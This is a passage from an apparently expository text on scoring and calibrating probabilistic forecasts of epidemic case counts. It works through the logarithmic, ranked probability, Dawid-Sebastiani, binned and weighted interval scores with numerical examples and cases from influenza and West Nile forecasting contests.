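The last column adds up to 14.89, and dividing by √6 gives Z* = 6.08. The positive sign means the errors are larger than expected under the forecasts. The logarithmic score gives 5.96 and the ranked probability score gives 4.46. With the correct negative binomial forecasts, the three values are −0.47, 0.40 and −0.44, so none of the tests indicates miscalibration.

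In Wei and Held's simulations, the tests rejected correct forecasts about as often as they should and had enough power to detect miscalibrated ones. Wei and Held also found the tests powerful in detecting miscalibration when applied to weekly counts of meningococcal disease in Germany from 2001 to 2006.

### Faults that a score test can miss

A score test reduces all the forecasts to one average, so two faults can offset each other. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution with mean μ but the forecast is Poisson with mean m, then

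E[(Y − m)²/m] = [μ + (μ − m)²]/m

which equals 1 not only when m = μ but also when m = μ + 1. A forecaster who predicts a mean of 2 when the true mean is 1 therefore has the expected DSS of a perfect forecaster. The forecast is too high, but it is also too wide, and the two errors cancel.

Other checks detect this fault, but some need many more forecasts than others. The mean logarithmic score is 0.09 lower than it should be, a gap that reaches two standard errors only after about 190 forecasts. The randomised PIT has a mean of 0.29 instead of 0.5, and that gap reaches two standard errors after about eight forecasts.

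A calibration test can miss a large error when there are few counts and the forecast is very wide. In the examples for *calibrationTest*, Meyer and Wei draw six counts from negative binomial distributions with r = 0.1 and means from 0.1 to 100. Forecasts that give all six a mean of 1 pass the test, with a p-value of 0.70 for the Dawid–Sebastiani score and 0.13 for the ranked probability score. With r = 0.1, even a mean of 100 gives a 50% chance of zero, so six counts contain little information about the means.

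Wei and Held's other tests use exceedances. For a continuous outcome, the chance of exceeding the forecast median is 50% whatever the median's value, so an assessor can check whether exceedances become more or less common as the forecast rises. For counts, the expected chance varies with the forecast. Under an ideal Poisson forecast, the chance of an observation above the median is 26% when the mean is 1 and 45% when it is 25, so the assessor has to compare the frequency of exceedances with the probability given by the forecasts. Testing many thresholds also increases the risk of a false alarm. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) deals with this by simulating the p-values that calibrated forecasts would produce and using them to adjust the observed p-values.

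The implemented score tests work only for Poisson and negative binomial forecasts, so they can't be used for most forecasts several weeks ahead. Held and Meyer warn more generally that calibration tests may require distributional assumptions. For other forecasts, the assessor can estimate E_i and V_i by simulating counts from each predictive distribution and scoring them.

### Dependent forecasts and short series

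The normal approximation also assumes that forecast errors are independent. This assumption is reasonable for correct one-week-ahead forecasts of a single series that use all past counts, but it fails for four-week-ahead forecasts issued every week. If many guests catch a disease at a large wedding, counts may be high for weeks afterwards, and the forecasts issued shortly before the wedding will all be too low, even if each was the best possible at the time.

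Suppose the error of a four-week-ahead forecast is the sum of four equally variable weekly surprises. Errors one week apart share three of the four, so their correlation is 0.75. Two weeks apart it is 0.5, and three weeks apart 0.25. Over a long series, the variance of the average error is larger than for independent errors by a factor of

1 + 2 × (0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 4

A year of 52 forecasts then provides about as much information on whether forecasts are too high or too low as 13 independent ones. If a 5% test for this bias ignores the dependence, it rejects ideal forecasts about a third of the time. For tests based on squared errors, such as the DSS test, the rejection rate is about 24% if the errors are roughly normal.

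Standard tests for a uniform PIT have the same problem because they assume independent values. *Uniform calibration tests for forecasting systems with small lead time* (Bröcker, 2022) constructs calibration tests from accumulated deviations, and their standard reference distribution also requires one-step-ahead forecasts. A simple precaution is to test only every fourth four-week-ahead forecast, which discards three quarters of the data. Another is to resample whole blocks of consecutive weeks, which preserves most of the dependence. Huang does this with eight-week blocks and finds that the small gaps between implied and actual coverage for syphilis are larger than chance would explain.

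Even one-week-ahead forecasts can be dependent if they cover several places, because an event such as a public holiday affects reporting everywhere at once. In the syphilis data, the distribution of the randomised PIT differs from uniform by at most 0.011. If the roughly 31,800 forecasts were independent, a standard Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would reject uniformity with a p-value of about 0.001. Huang treats the gap as purely descriptive because of the dependence. A deviation of one percentage point hardly matters to a health agency, even if it is statistically significant.

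In short series, the normal approximation is often the problem. Suppose a district has a Poisson forecast with mean 0.1 every week, and no cases occur for a whole year. Each week contributes (0.1 − 1)/√12 = −0.26 to the DSS test, so Z* is −0.26 × √52 = −1.87 and the p-value is 0.06. The test doesn't reject the forecasts, and no other outcome could give a lower Z*. Yet under these forecasts, the probability of 52 weeks without a case is e^(−5.2), or 0.55%. The assessor can avoid the approximation by simulating many years from the forecasts and counting how often the statistic is at least as extreme as the observed value.

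Simulation can't make up for a lack of data, however. Some of the COVID-19 evaluations in Wolffram cover only twelve weeks per country and horizon. Over twelve independent weeks, 50% intervals with correct coverage could easily contain anywhere from three to nine observations. A forecaster whose 95% intervals actually cover only 80% of observations would capture at least eleven of the twelve more than a quarter of the time.

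## Scoring rules for full count distributions

Calibration checks can show that a forecast is faulty but cannot rank two forecasts that both pass, so assessors use proper scoring rules to rank them. The common ones for counts are the logarithmic score, the ranked probability score (RPS) and the Dawid-Sebastiani score (DSS). The first two predate epidemic forecasting. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the logarithmic score to a 1952 paper by Good, and *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) credits the RPS to Epstein in 1969. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the general theory took shape in the 1970s, with applications in meteorology, economics and psychology.

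### Three scores and two forecasts

Let y be the observed count, and μ and σ the mean and standard deviation of the forecast. With natural logarithms, the scores are

logarithmic score = −log p(y)

RPS = Σ [P(k) − 1{y ≤ k}]², summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

DSS = (y − μ)²/σ² + 2 log σ

where 1{y ≤ k} is 1 if the observed count is k or less, and 0 otherwise. Lower is better for all three. Readers who look up the formulas should check the signs. Held and Meyer print the logarithmic score without its minus sign and the first term of the DSS with a minus sign it should not have. Gneiting and Raftery reverse all the signs on purpose, so that higher is better.

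Suppose two forecasts of next week's case count both have mean 4. Forecast A is a Poisson distribution, with variance 4, and forecast B is a negative binomial distribution with r = 2, which has variance 12. The table gives each forecast's scores if four cases occur and if nine occur.

| | 4 cases: A | 4 cases: B | 9 cases: A | 9 cases: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | 1.63 | 2.21 | 4.33 | 3.54 |
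| RPS | 0.45 | 0.81 | 3.91 | 3.70 |
| DSS | 1.39 | 2.48 | 7.64 | 4.57 |

The logarithmic score and the DSS can be checked by hand. Forecast A gives nine cases a probability of 1.32%, so its logarithmic score if nine occur is −log 0.0132 = 4.33. Its DSS for the same count is 25/4 + log 4 = 7.64. Under every rule, A scores better than B if four cases occur, because it puts more probability on and around that count, and B scores better if nine occur.

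### Why honest forecasts score best

Suppose a forecaster believes P but reports Q. Under the logarithmic score, the misreport raises the expected penalty by

Σ p(k) log[p(k)/q(k)]

which statisticians call the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It cannot be negative. Since log x is never more than x − 1,

Σ p(k) log[q(k)/p(k)] ≤ Σ p(k)[q(k)/p(k) − 1] ≤ 0

and both sides are zero only if q(k) = p(k) for every k. The logarithmic score is therefore strictly proper.

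Without the logarithm, the score would be the probability the forecaster gave to the observed count. Gneiting and Raftery show that this score is improper. A forecaster who believes A would score 0.143 on average by reporting it, but 0.195 by reporting that four cases are certain.

The argument for the RPS starts with the Brier score, which applies to yes-or-no questions. Take the question of whether there will be k cases or fewer. The forecaster believes the probability is P(k) and reports Q(k), and the Brier score is the squared distance between Q(k) and the outcome, 1 or 0. Its expected value is

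P(k)[1 − P(k)] + [Q(k) − P(k)]²

Only the second term depends on the report, and it is zero when Q(k) = P(k). The RPS asks this question for every k and adds up the Brier scores, so misreporting raises the expected RPS by

Σ [Q(k) − P(k)]²

This is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The RPS is therefore strictly proper too, if the distributions have finite means.

The RPS is also the count form of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which meteorologists use for quantities such as temperature. The CRPS replaces the sum with an integral over all real thresholds x:

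CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1{y ≤ x}]² dx

For a count forecast, F is flat between neighbouring whole numbers. The CRPS integral from k to k + 1 is therefore [P(k) − 1{y ≤ k}]², and adding these pieces gives the RPS exactly. Software that calculates the CRPS of a count distribution thus returns its RPS.

For the DSS, let the forecaster believe in a mean μ and standard deviation σ but report m and s. The expected score is

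[σ² + (μ − m)²]/s² + 2 log s

The best m is μ, which leaves σ²/s² + 2 log s. The derivative with respect to s is −2σ²/s³ + 2/s, which is zero when s = σ, so the honest report is best. Without the 2 log s term, forecasters could shrink the penalty by stating an enormous variance. Meyer and Paul call this shortened score improper in *Proper Scoring Rules for Poisson or Negative Binomial Predictions*, the help page for the scores in the R package surveillance. The package omits the shortened score by default. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, describes another shortcut, which adds the variance to the squared error. This rewards forecasters for claiming a variance of zero.

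The DSS is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on the forecast's mean and variance. A forecast that assigns probability 3/7 to zero cases and 4/7 to seven cases has mean 4 and variance 12, the same as B. Its DSS therefore always equals B's, even though it rules out every count from one to six. If four cases occur, its logarithmic score is infinite and its RPS is 1.71, compared with 0.81 for B.

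### What the scores are on average

One week says little about which forecaster is better. The next table gives the expected scores when the counts really follow A or B.

| Counts follow | Forecast | Logarithmic score | RPS | DSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 2.09 | 1.11 | 2.39 |
| A | B | 2.30 | 1.22 | 2.82 |
| B | B | 2.45 | 1.82 | 3.48 |
| B | A | 2.85 | 1.94 | 4.39 |

The correct forecast has the better average score in each pair, as it must under a proper score. But forecasting B gives a worse average when the counts follow B than when they follow A, because counts from B are harder to predict. An average RPS of 1.8 is therefore neither good nor bad in itself, and Gneiting and Raftery say that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

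The table also shows that issuing A when B is right, which is overconfident, adds 0.40 to the expected logarithmic score, while the opposite mistake, underconfidence, adds 0.21. For the DSS, the figures are 0.90 and 0.43. The RPS adds 0.11 in both cases, because [Q(k) − P(k)]² is the same whichever distribution is true. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* describes the same pattern for continuous forecasts, where the logarithmic score and the DSS penalise overconfidence much more severely than underconfidence and the RPS penalises both fairly lightly.

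A larger average difference in score doesn't necessarily make the better forecast easier to identify, because the scores also vary more from week to week. If B is right, the average difference in score reaches two standard errors after about 48 independent weeks under either the logarithmic score or the RPS. Under the DSS it takes about 100 weeks, because a few very high counts dominate the differences. If A is right, such counts are rare, and 20 to 30 weeks are enough under any of the three scores.

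### Why B's advantage varies

When nine cases occur, B's advantage is 0.78 under the logarithmic score, 0.22 under the RPS and 3.07 under the DSS. Part of the difference between the DSS and the logarithmic score is due to scale, because for a normal forecast the DSS is twice the logarithmic score minus a constant. Halving the DSS advantage to adjust for this gives 1.53, which is still about twice the advantage under the logarithmic score.

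The rest comes from the shape of the distributions. A difference in logarithmic scores is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. B gives nine cases a probability of 2.89%, which is 2.2 times A's 1.32%, and log 2.2 is 0.78. Half the DSS difference is the same log ratio for normal distributions with the means and variances of A and B. At nine, the wider normal curve is 4.6 times as high as the narrower one. A Poisson distribution with mean 4 has a longer upper tail than the matching normal curve, so A wasn't as wrong about nine cases as its variance suggests, but the DSS doesn't account for this.

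The RPS compares cumulative probabilities instead. The observed count was nine, so the event "five or fewer cases" did not occur. A gave this event a probability of 79% and B gave it 74%, so their Brier scores are 0.62 and 0.54. B does better on every threshold from five to eight, by a total of 0.54, but worse on the other thresholds, by a total of 0.32. For example, B gave zero cases a probability of 11%, while A gave it 2%. Both forecasts had a mean of about four cases, which was about five too low, and most of the RPS reflects this shared error.

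### Densities are not probabilities

The logarithmic score is −log p(y) for a count forecast, where p(y) is the probability of the observed count y, and −log f(y) for a continuous forecast, where f is the density. The two scores are not directly comparable because a density is probability per unit, so its value depends on the unit and can exceed 1. If a forecaster measures cases in thousands instead of single cases, the density becomes 1,000 times as high and the score falls by log 1,000, or 6.9. A model for the logarithm of the count causes the same problem. The density of the log count is y times the density of the count, so for a count of 1,000 the score is also 6.9 too low.

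Forecasters can exploit this by replacing the probability at each whole number in forecast A with a narrow normal curve that has the same total probability and a standard deviation of 0.01. In practice the forecast has not changed, but its density at 4 is 0.195 × 39.9 = 7.8, so the score for four cases drops from 1.63 to −2.05. Narrower curves would lower it without limit. Gneiting and Raftery warn that the logarithmic score encourages such artificially high densities when outcomes are discrete, and report that the problem arose in a forecasting challenge at a 2005 workshop in Southampton.

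The repair is to turn the density into probabilities before scoring it. Each whole number gets the probability in the cell around it:

p(k) = F(k + ½) − F(k − ½) for k = 1, 2, 3, …

p(0) = F(½)

The first cell includes anything below zero, so the probabilities add up to one. For the forecast with narrow curves, this method recovers the probability of 0.195 and gives a score of 1.63. These cells apply when the forecaster rounds to the nearest whole number. If the forecaster rounds down, the cell for k runs from k to k + 1 instead.

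For a wide, smooth distribution, using the cell probability instead of the density makes little difference at most counts. A normal distribution with mean 4 and variance 12 has a density of 0.1152 at 4 and a probability of 0.1148 between 3.5 and 4.5, so both scores round to 2.16. This is why rounding hardly changed Meyer's scores for the Swiss influenza counts. The difference can matter a great deal at zero, where a log-normal density is zero and its logarithmic score is therefore infinite in any week without cases. For a log-normal distribution with mean 4 and variance 12, the cell probability at zero is 0.8% and the score is 4.82, compared with 2.20 for B.

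The RPS and the DSS avoid the problem, because neither uses the density at a single point.

### Scoring simulated forecasts

All three scores have formulas for Poisson and negative binomial forecasts, but the RPS is an infinite sum, and cutting it off too early leaves out part of the penalty. Meyer and Paul's function stops by default at 40 standard deviations above the mean and warns if that is not far enough. R-universe's *Prediction scores*, a tutorial with simulated Poisson counts, uses one cut-off for all forecasts and then checks how much probability lies below it, which for one forecast is only 89%.

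Many epidemic forecasts are sets of simulated counts, and for these there is a more convenient version of the RPS. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, then

RPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

To see why, note that the distance between two whole numbers a and b is the number of thresholds k that separate them:

|a − b| = Σ [1{a ≤ k} − 1{b ≤ k}]²

Taking expectations gives E|X − y| = Σ [P(k) − 2P(k)1{y ≤ k} + 1{y ≤ k}] and E|X − X′| = Σ 2P(k)[1 − P(k)]. Subtracting half of E|X − X′| from E|X − y| gives Σ [P(k) − 1{y ≤ k}]².

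The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the observed count. The second term, which is subtracted, is larger when the forecast states more uncertainty. If nine cases occur, A scores 5.02 − 1.11 = 3.91 and B scores 5.52 − 1.82 = 3.70. B's simulated counts are further from nine on average, but its score is lower, and therefore better, because more is subtracted for its uncertainty. For a forecast of a single number, the second term is zero and the RPS is the absolute error.

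With m simulated counts, the assessor replaces both expectations with averages:

RPS = (1/m) Σ |X_i − y| − [1/(2m²)] Σ Σ |X_i − X_j|

Suppose the simulated counts are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9, and four cases occur. The distances from 4 are 3, 2, 1, 1 and 5, and average 2.4. The distances within the ten pairs of simulated counts add up to 38. The double sum counts each pair twice, so the second term is 76/50 = 1.52, and the RPS is 2.4 − 1.52 = 0.88.

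The double sum is slow for large samples. The Ebola forecasts in *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* consist of 5,000 simulations each, which makes 25 million differences per score. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, therefore sort the counts first and use an equivalent formula with a single sum:

RPS = (2/m²) Σ (X_(i) − y)(m·1{y < X_(i)} − i + ½)

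where X_(i) is the i-th smallest count. It also gives 0.88 in the example.

Computing the RPS from m simulations makes a forecast look worse than it is, by ½E|X − X′|/m on average. For forecast B, this bias is 0.09 with 20 simulations, almost as much as the expected penalty for issuing A instead of B, but only 0.002 with 1,000. Dividing the double sum by 2m(m − 1) instead of 2m² removes the bias. The correction matters when one team submits 20 simulations and another submits 1,000.

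The logarithmic score is much harder to calculate from simulations. None of the five simulated counts above is 4, so the estimated probability of four cases is zero and the score is infinite. Running more simulations helps, but doesn't always solve the problem. B gives 20 cases a probability of 0.07%, so its exact score for that count is 7.26, but there is a 50% chance that none of 1,000 simulations from B equals 20. A single infinite score makes the average over the whole season infinite. When counts are large, this can happen even for the most likely count. In a negative binomial distribution with mean 500 and r = 10, that count has a probability of only about 0.26%, and there is a 7% chance that none of 1,000 simulations equals it.

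The best remedy is to average probabilities instead of counting the simulations that match the observed count, as Bracher and Held do for hhh4. The assessor stops each simulation before its last draw, then averages the probabilities that the distributions for that draw give to the observed count. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016) tested the method in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* on a continuous distribution they knew exactly. Under the logarithmic score, it typically needed only 50 draws to do better than a smoothed histogram of 20,000 simulated values.

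When a forecast combines several simulations, the assessor has to average their probabilities before taking the logarithm. Suppose two simulations end in Poisson distributions with means of 2 and 6, and nine cases occur. The probabilities of nine cases are 0.02% and 6.9%, which average 3.5%, so the combined forecast's logarithmic score is 3.37. Averaging the two simulations' logarithmic scores would instead give 5.62, which is the average score of two separate forecasts.

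If the last distribution is unknown, Held and Meyer suggest kernel density estimation, which replaces each simulated value with a small smooth curve and adds the curves up. This is risky for counts because the result is a density that depends on the width of the curves, which standard rules reduce as the sample grows. With the rule that Krüger and colleagues use, 5,000 simulations from A give a score of about 1.54 for four cases, compared with the correct 1.63. Five million simulations give a worse answer, about 0.22, because the curves have shrunk to spikes on the whole numbers. The scoringutils package does not calculate the logarithmic score for whole-number samples because such smoothing may be inappropriate for them.

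Another option is to fit a normal distribution to the simulations and take its logarithmic score. Krüger and colleagues point out that this ranks forecasts exactly as the DSS does. For small samples, *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) relays the advice to use the CRPS, which is the RPS for counts, instead of the logarithmic score.

### The case for each rule

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecast assigned to the observed count. Gneiting and Raftery cite Bernardo's argument that only this probability should matter when judging a scientist's conclusions. Bernardo also proved that, under certain conditions, the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper score with this property. The score is also directly linked to statistical inference, since the total difference between two forecasters' scores is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. Its severe penalty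 for overconfidence can be useful too. The scoringutils paper suggests using it for forecasts of hospital bed demand, where it may be better to be too cautious than too confident.

The severity of the logarithmic score is also the main objection to it. If a forecaster gives zero probability to a count that then occurs, their average score is infinitely bad, however good their other forecasts were. The score also gives no credit for probability placed close to the observed count. In an example from the scoringutils paper, two forecasters each give a 35% probability to a football match having two goals, and it does have two. One puts most of the remaining probability on nearby numbers and the other puts much of it far away, but they get the same logarithmic score.

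The RPS rewards near misses, which is usually what matters for planning. If nine patients arrive, a hospital that prepared for eight is better off than one that prepared for two. Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* that the RPS is also in units of cases. It can compare distributions with single-number forecasts, and agencies that collect only quantiles can approximate it with the weighted interval score.

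However, the RPS hardly penalises forecasters for ignoring rare large outbreaks. Suppose B is right and a forecaster copies it, but moves all the probability of 20 or more cases to 19. A week with 20 or more cases should occur about once in eight years. The change raises the expected RPS by 0.00001 a week. Even in a week with 20 cases, it adds only 0.005 to a score of 14.2, whereas the logarithmic score would be infinite. An agency that wants warnings of rare large outbreaks should not rely on the RPS alone.

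The DSS is the easiest score to calculate, and the only one available when a forecaster supplies just a mean and a variance. It suits hhh4, which has exact formulas for both. But R-universe advises care when distributions are skewed, and most count distributions are. Under forecast B, zero cases are nearly three times as likely as eight, but both get a DSS of 3.82 because they are equally far from the mean. The DSS also cannot be calculated if all the simulated counts are zero, because the variance is then zero. This can easily happen in a district with few cases.

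### Reporting several scores

Krüger and colleagues call the choice between rewarding near misses and looking only at the observed outcome "ultimately subjective". Held and Meyer recommend reporting several scores, and their forecasts of Swiss influenza-like illness up to 30 weeks ahead show why. The mean DSS clearly favoured hhh4 (16.13, against 19.61 for GLARMA). The logarithmic score slightly favoured GLARMA (9.12 against 9.25), which means that GLARMA gave the observed counts somewhat higher probabilities on average. Held and Meyer attribute GLARMA's poor DSS to the excessive uncertainty of its long-term forecasts, a fault that the logarithmic score alone would not have revealed.

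The choice of score can change which model ranks first. Brehmer and colleagues compared five models that forecast the expected number of earthquakes in 8,993 cells covering Italy, where almost all the counts are zero. They used squared error and the Poisson score, x − y log x, where x is the forecast expected count and y is the observed count. The Poisson score is the logarithmic score of a Poisson forecast without the terms that depend only on y, and it is lowest on average when x is the true mean, even if the counts are not Poisson. One model came first under squared error (0.8407, against 0.8421 for a weighted average of three models), while the weighted average came first under the Poisson score (2.69 against 2.71). Both scores average over every threshold at which someone might decide to act. Squared error weights all thresholds equally, but the Poisson score weights each in inverse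 proportion to its size, so it puts more emphasis on distinguishing very low expected counts.

For a forecaster who believes B, reporting B is always an optimal choice under the logarithmic score, the RPS and the DSS, so an agency can use all three without giving honest forecasters conflicting incentives. Under error measures for single numbers, the same forecaster would have had to report 2, 3, 4 or 6 cases, depending on the measure. Reporting several scores still gives forecasters more chances to find one that they win, so an agency should announce its main score in advance.

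## Scoring forecasts submitted as bins or quantiles

The logarithmic score and the RPS use the whole predictive distribution, but shared forecasting projects rarely collect it. Their organisers may receive forecasts from dozens of teams each week, for every state and for several weeks ahead. Some teams have a formula for their distribution and others have thousands of simulated counts, so organisers need a format any model can produce, and most have chosen bins or quantiles.

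Bins work well if the organisers know roughly what range to expect. Teams in CDC's FluSight influenza contests used to forecast the percentage of outpatient visits due to influenza-like illness, which stays within familiar limits. *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* describes the bins as a tenth of a percentage point wide from 0 to 13%, with one more for anything higher. Bracher and colleagues explain that COVID-19 counts varied too much between places and over time for organisers to define sensible bins while teams were working under pressure. Bins of five cases suit a small county, but a national count of up to 100,000 would need 20,000 of them. Quantiles adapt to the size of the count, so a team can describe either forecast with the same 23 quantile levels.

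### The logarithmic score for bins

If the observed count falls in bin i, the binned logarithmic score is log p_i, where p_i is the probability the forecaster gave to that bin. Contest organisers usually don't negate this score, so a perfect score is 0 and all others are negative. The score is proper for the bin probabilities, but it ignores how a forecast distributes probability within a bin.

The table shows what this means for forecast A (the Poisson distribution with mean 4) and forecast B (the negative binomial distribution with mean 4 and r = 2).

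| Observed bin | Probability: A | Probability: B | Score: A | Score: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 11.1% | −4.00 | −2.20 |
| 1–5 | 76.7% | 62.6% | −0.27 | −0.47 |
| 6–10 | 21.2% | 20.9% | −1.55 | −1.56 |
| 11–15 | 0.28% | 4.4% | −5.87 | −3.12 |

B assigned more than twice as much probability to exactly nine cases as A did, but if nine cases occur, A's binned score is very slightly better. Most of A's probability in that bin was on six and seven cases, but the score depends only on the bin's total probability. The two forecasts' scores still differ clearly if there are no cases or more than ten.

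A forecaster who gives the observed bin a probability of zero would otherwise score minus infinity, so contests set a floor of −10, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. CDC's *Forecast Evaluation*, a page of rules for an earlier influenza contest, also gives −10 to teams that miss a week.

Bracher and colleagues note that the floor makes the score improper. Suppose a forecaster believes a bin has a very small probability ε. Reporting zero instead lowers the expected score by ε(log ε + 10), because the score changes from log ε to −10 when the count falls in that bin. Moving ε to the other bins raises the expected score by about ε. Reporting zero therefore improves the expected score when log ε is below −9, or when ε is below about 1 in 8,100. The gain is at most 0.00005 per bin, so the incentive is negligible in practice.

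### Credit for neighbouring bins

A more serious problem arose from an attempt to make the score more forgiving. In the influenza contest described in *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*, the organisers added the probabilities of the bins on either side:

score = log(p_{i−1} + p_i + p_{i+1})

In CDC's example, a forecaster gives the season a 20% chance of starting in week 44, 30% in week 45 and 10% in week 46. If it starts in week 45, the three probabilities are added and the score is log 0.6 = −0.51. Later contests still counted one week either side for the timing of the season, but counted five bins either side for the percentage of visits, so any probability placed within half a percentage point of the observed value counted in full.

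The organisers wanted to measure "accuracy of practical significance". A health department hardly cares whether the percentage is 3.1 or 3.2, and the published figure may change by that much when late reports arrive. But Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, shows that the rule rewards dishonest forecasts. Suppose a forecaster believes that the season will peak in week 3, 4 or 5, with a probability of one third each. The forecaster can report this, or claim to be certain of week 4:

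| Actual peak | Honest forecast: probability credited | Score | Certain of week 4: probability credited | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 3 | 2/3 | −0.405 | 1 | 0 |
| Week 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Week 5 | 2/3 | −0.405 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | −0.270 | | 0 |

The false claim gets a perfect score whatever happens, although the forecaster thinks it is twice as likely to be wrong as right.

Bracher explains the general pattern by rewriting the score. If d is the number of bins credited on each side, blur the forecast by replacing each probability with the average over that bin and its d neighbours either side:

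blurred p_i = (p_{i−d} + … + p_{i+d}) / (2d + 1)

The contest score is then the ordinary logarithmic score of the blurred forecast, plus the constant log(2d + 1). Since the ordinary score is proper, forecasters maximize their expected score when the blurred forecast matches their belief. They therefore do best by submitting a sharper forecast that becomes their belief when blurred.

The sharper forecast can look odd. Suppose a forecaster believes that week 4 has a probability of one third and weeks 2, 3, 5 and 6 have one sixth each. The forecaster does best by submitting 50% for week 3, 50% for week 5 and nothing for week 4, the most likely week. This raises the expected score from −0.637, the value for submitting the actual beliefs, to −0.462. In another of Bracher's examples, a forecaster who thinks there is a 60% chance of a peak in week 2 does best by submitting a probability of about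 91% for week 3.

Bracher then made the same alteration to the forecasts that Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted for the whole United States in 2016/17. The average score improved for all seven targets. It improved most for the percentage of visits one week ahead, from −0.30 to −0.19, which is equivalent to 12% more credited probability in a typical week. The altered forecasts consisted of separate spikes with gaps between them, which would be of little use to a health department.

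Bracher strongly doubts that any team did this on purpose, but a team that tunes its model to the contest score could end up with overly sharp forecasts without realising why. Some teams avoided this. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* describes one that used the ordinary logarithmic score to weight the models it combined.

The organisers knew that the score was improper, and Reich and colleagues had said so in an assessment of the contests. Bracher published the criticism as a letter, and Reich, Osthus and colleagues (2019), including CDC staff, replied. Their reply, *Scoring probabilistic forecasts to maximize public health interpretability*, discusses how useful different scores are in public health. From the 2019–20 season, CDC again credited only the observed bin, a change that *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific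 incidence data for small geographic units* attributes to this exchange.

The organisers' aim was reasonable, and there are proper ways to pursue it. Wider bins with fixed edges would treat small differences as unimportant, although two nearly identical values could still fall on opposite sides of an edge. Scores that account for distance, such as the RPS, avoid edges.

### The 2020 West Nile challenge

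CDC and the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists used the binned score, without credit for neighbouring bins, in a challenge to forecast West Nile neuroinvasive disease, the severe form that affects the nervous system. Holcomb, Mathis and colleagues (2023) report the results in *Evaluation of an open forecasting challenge*. Teams forecast how many cases each of 3,108 US counties would report in 2020. In an average year, 88% of counties report none, and the mean is 0.38 cases per county.

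The 15 bins were 0, 1–5, 6–10 and so on up to 50, then three bins each 50 cases wide, and one for more than 200. Fifteen teams submitted forecasts by the end of April and could update them at the end of May, June and July. Most cases are reported between July and October. The score was the average logarithm of the probability given to the observed bin, with a floor of −10 per county.

Holcomb and colleagues compared the teams with several simple forecasts. One gave all 15 bins the same probability, which always scores log(1/15) = −2.71. Another gave zero cases a probability of 1 in every county. It scores −10 in each of the 181 counties that had at least one case and 0 in the rest, so its average is −10 × 181/3,108 = −0.58. An ensemble that averaged the bin probabilities of all the teams and a negative binomial baseline improved from −0.357 in April to −0.253 in July.

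The negative binomial baseline was much harder to beat. For each county, Holcomb and colleagues fitted a negative binomial distribution to past yearly counts and calculated the bin probabilities from it. The baseline used no weather, mosquito or population data, yet it outscored the ensemble at every deadline. Only one team, UCD, finished ahead of it, by 0.007 (P = 0.98). Over all the counties, that lead adds up to 22 points, little more than a team would lose by scoring at the floor in two counties.

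Two other models that relied on past cases were also among the top five at every deadline. The team MSSM submitted a weighted version of each county's historical counts. Holcomb and colleagues later fitted a model that predicts the logarithm of this year's cases plus one (to allow for zeros) from last year's. Teams that used climate or population data tended to score better than teams that didn't, while teams that used mosquito data scored worse. There were few teams, and their methods and data varied together, so this does not show that mosquito data are unhelpful.

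These average scores mostly reflect the counties without cases. A forecast that gave every county the same 88% chance of no cases would have scored −0.24 on whether there were any cases, before any further penalty for predicting how many. That is close to the ensemble's score for the full set of bins, although the ensemble was much better at picking out which counties would have cases. An agency deciding where to control mosquitoes would also want to know how well forecasts separate counties with cases from those without, so Holcomb and colleagues measured this too. The ensemble did better than any team.

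The forecasts for all the counties also covered only the 2020 season, when disease activity was low. Between 2005 and 2020, the number of counties with cases ranged from 167 to 693 a year, with a median of 409. Teams generally overestimated the probability of cases, but forecasts that were right on average over many years would also have done so in 2020. The ranking could have been different in a year with a large outbreak.

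### The weighted interval score

For forecasts submitted as quantiles, the usual score is the weighted interval score (WIS). It starts with the interval score for a central prediction interval with ends l and u and nominal level 1 − α:

IS_α = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance of y below l or above u)

The distance is zero if the observed count y is inside the interval. The width term penalises vague forecasts, and the distance term penalises misses, more severely for intervals with a higher nominal level. Missing by one case adds 4 to the score for a 50% interval and 20 for a 90% interval.

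The WIS combines K such intervals with the median m:

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (α/2) × IS_α] / (K + ½)

Suppose forecasters A and B each submit a median, a 50% interval and a 90% interval, and nine cases occur. The calculation is:

| Step | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 4 | 3 |
| Half its distance from 9 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| 50% interval | 3–5 | 1–6 |
| Interval score | 2 + 4 × 4 = 18 | 5 + 4 × 3 = 17 |
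| Multiplied by 0.25 | 4.50 | 4.25 |
| 90% interval | 1–8 | 0–11 |
| Interval score | 7 + 20 × 1 = 27 | 11 + 0 = 11 |
| Multiplied by 0.05 | 1.35 | 0.55 |
| Total | 8.35 | 7.80 |
| WIS (total divided by 2.5) | 3.34 | 3.12 |

Lower scores are better, so B does better, as it did under the RPS. B's median was further from nine, but its wider intervals reduced the penalties for missing it.

The weighted interval score (WIS) is the sum of a spread term and penalties for overprediction and underprediction. The spread term depends on the widths of the intervals. The overprediction penalty applies when the observed count falls below an interval or the median, and the underprediction penalty applies when it falls above.

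| Cases | Forecast | Spread | Overprediction | Underprediction | WIS | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0.34 | 2.40 | 0 | 2.74 | 2.89 |
| 0 | B | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.72 | 2.18 |
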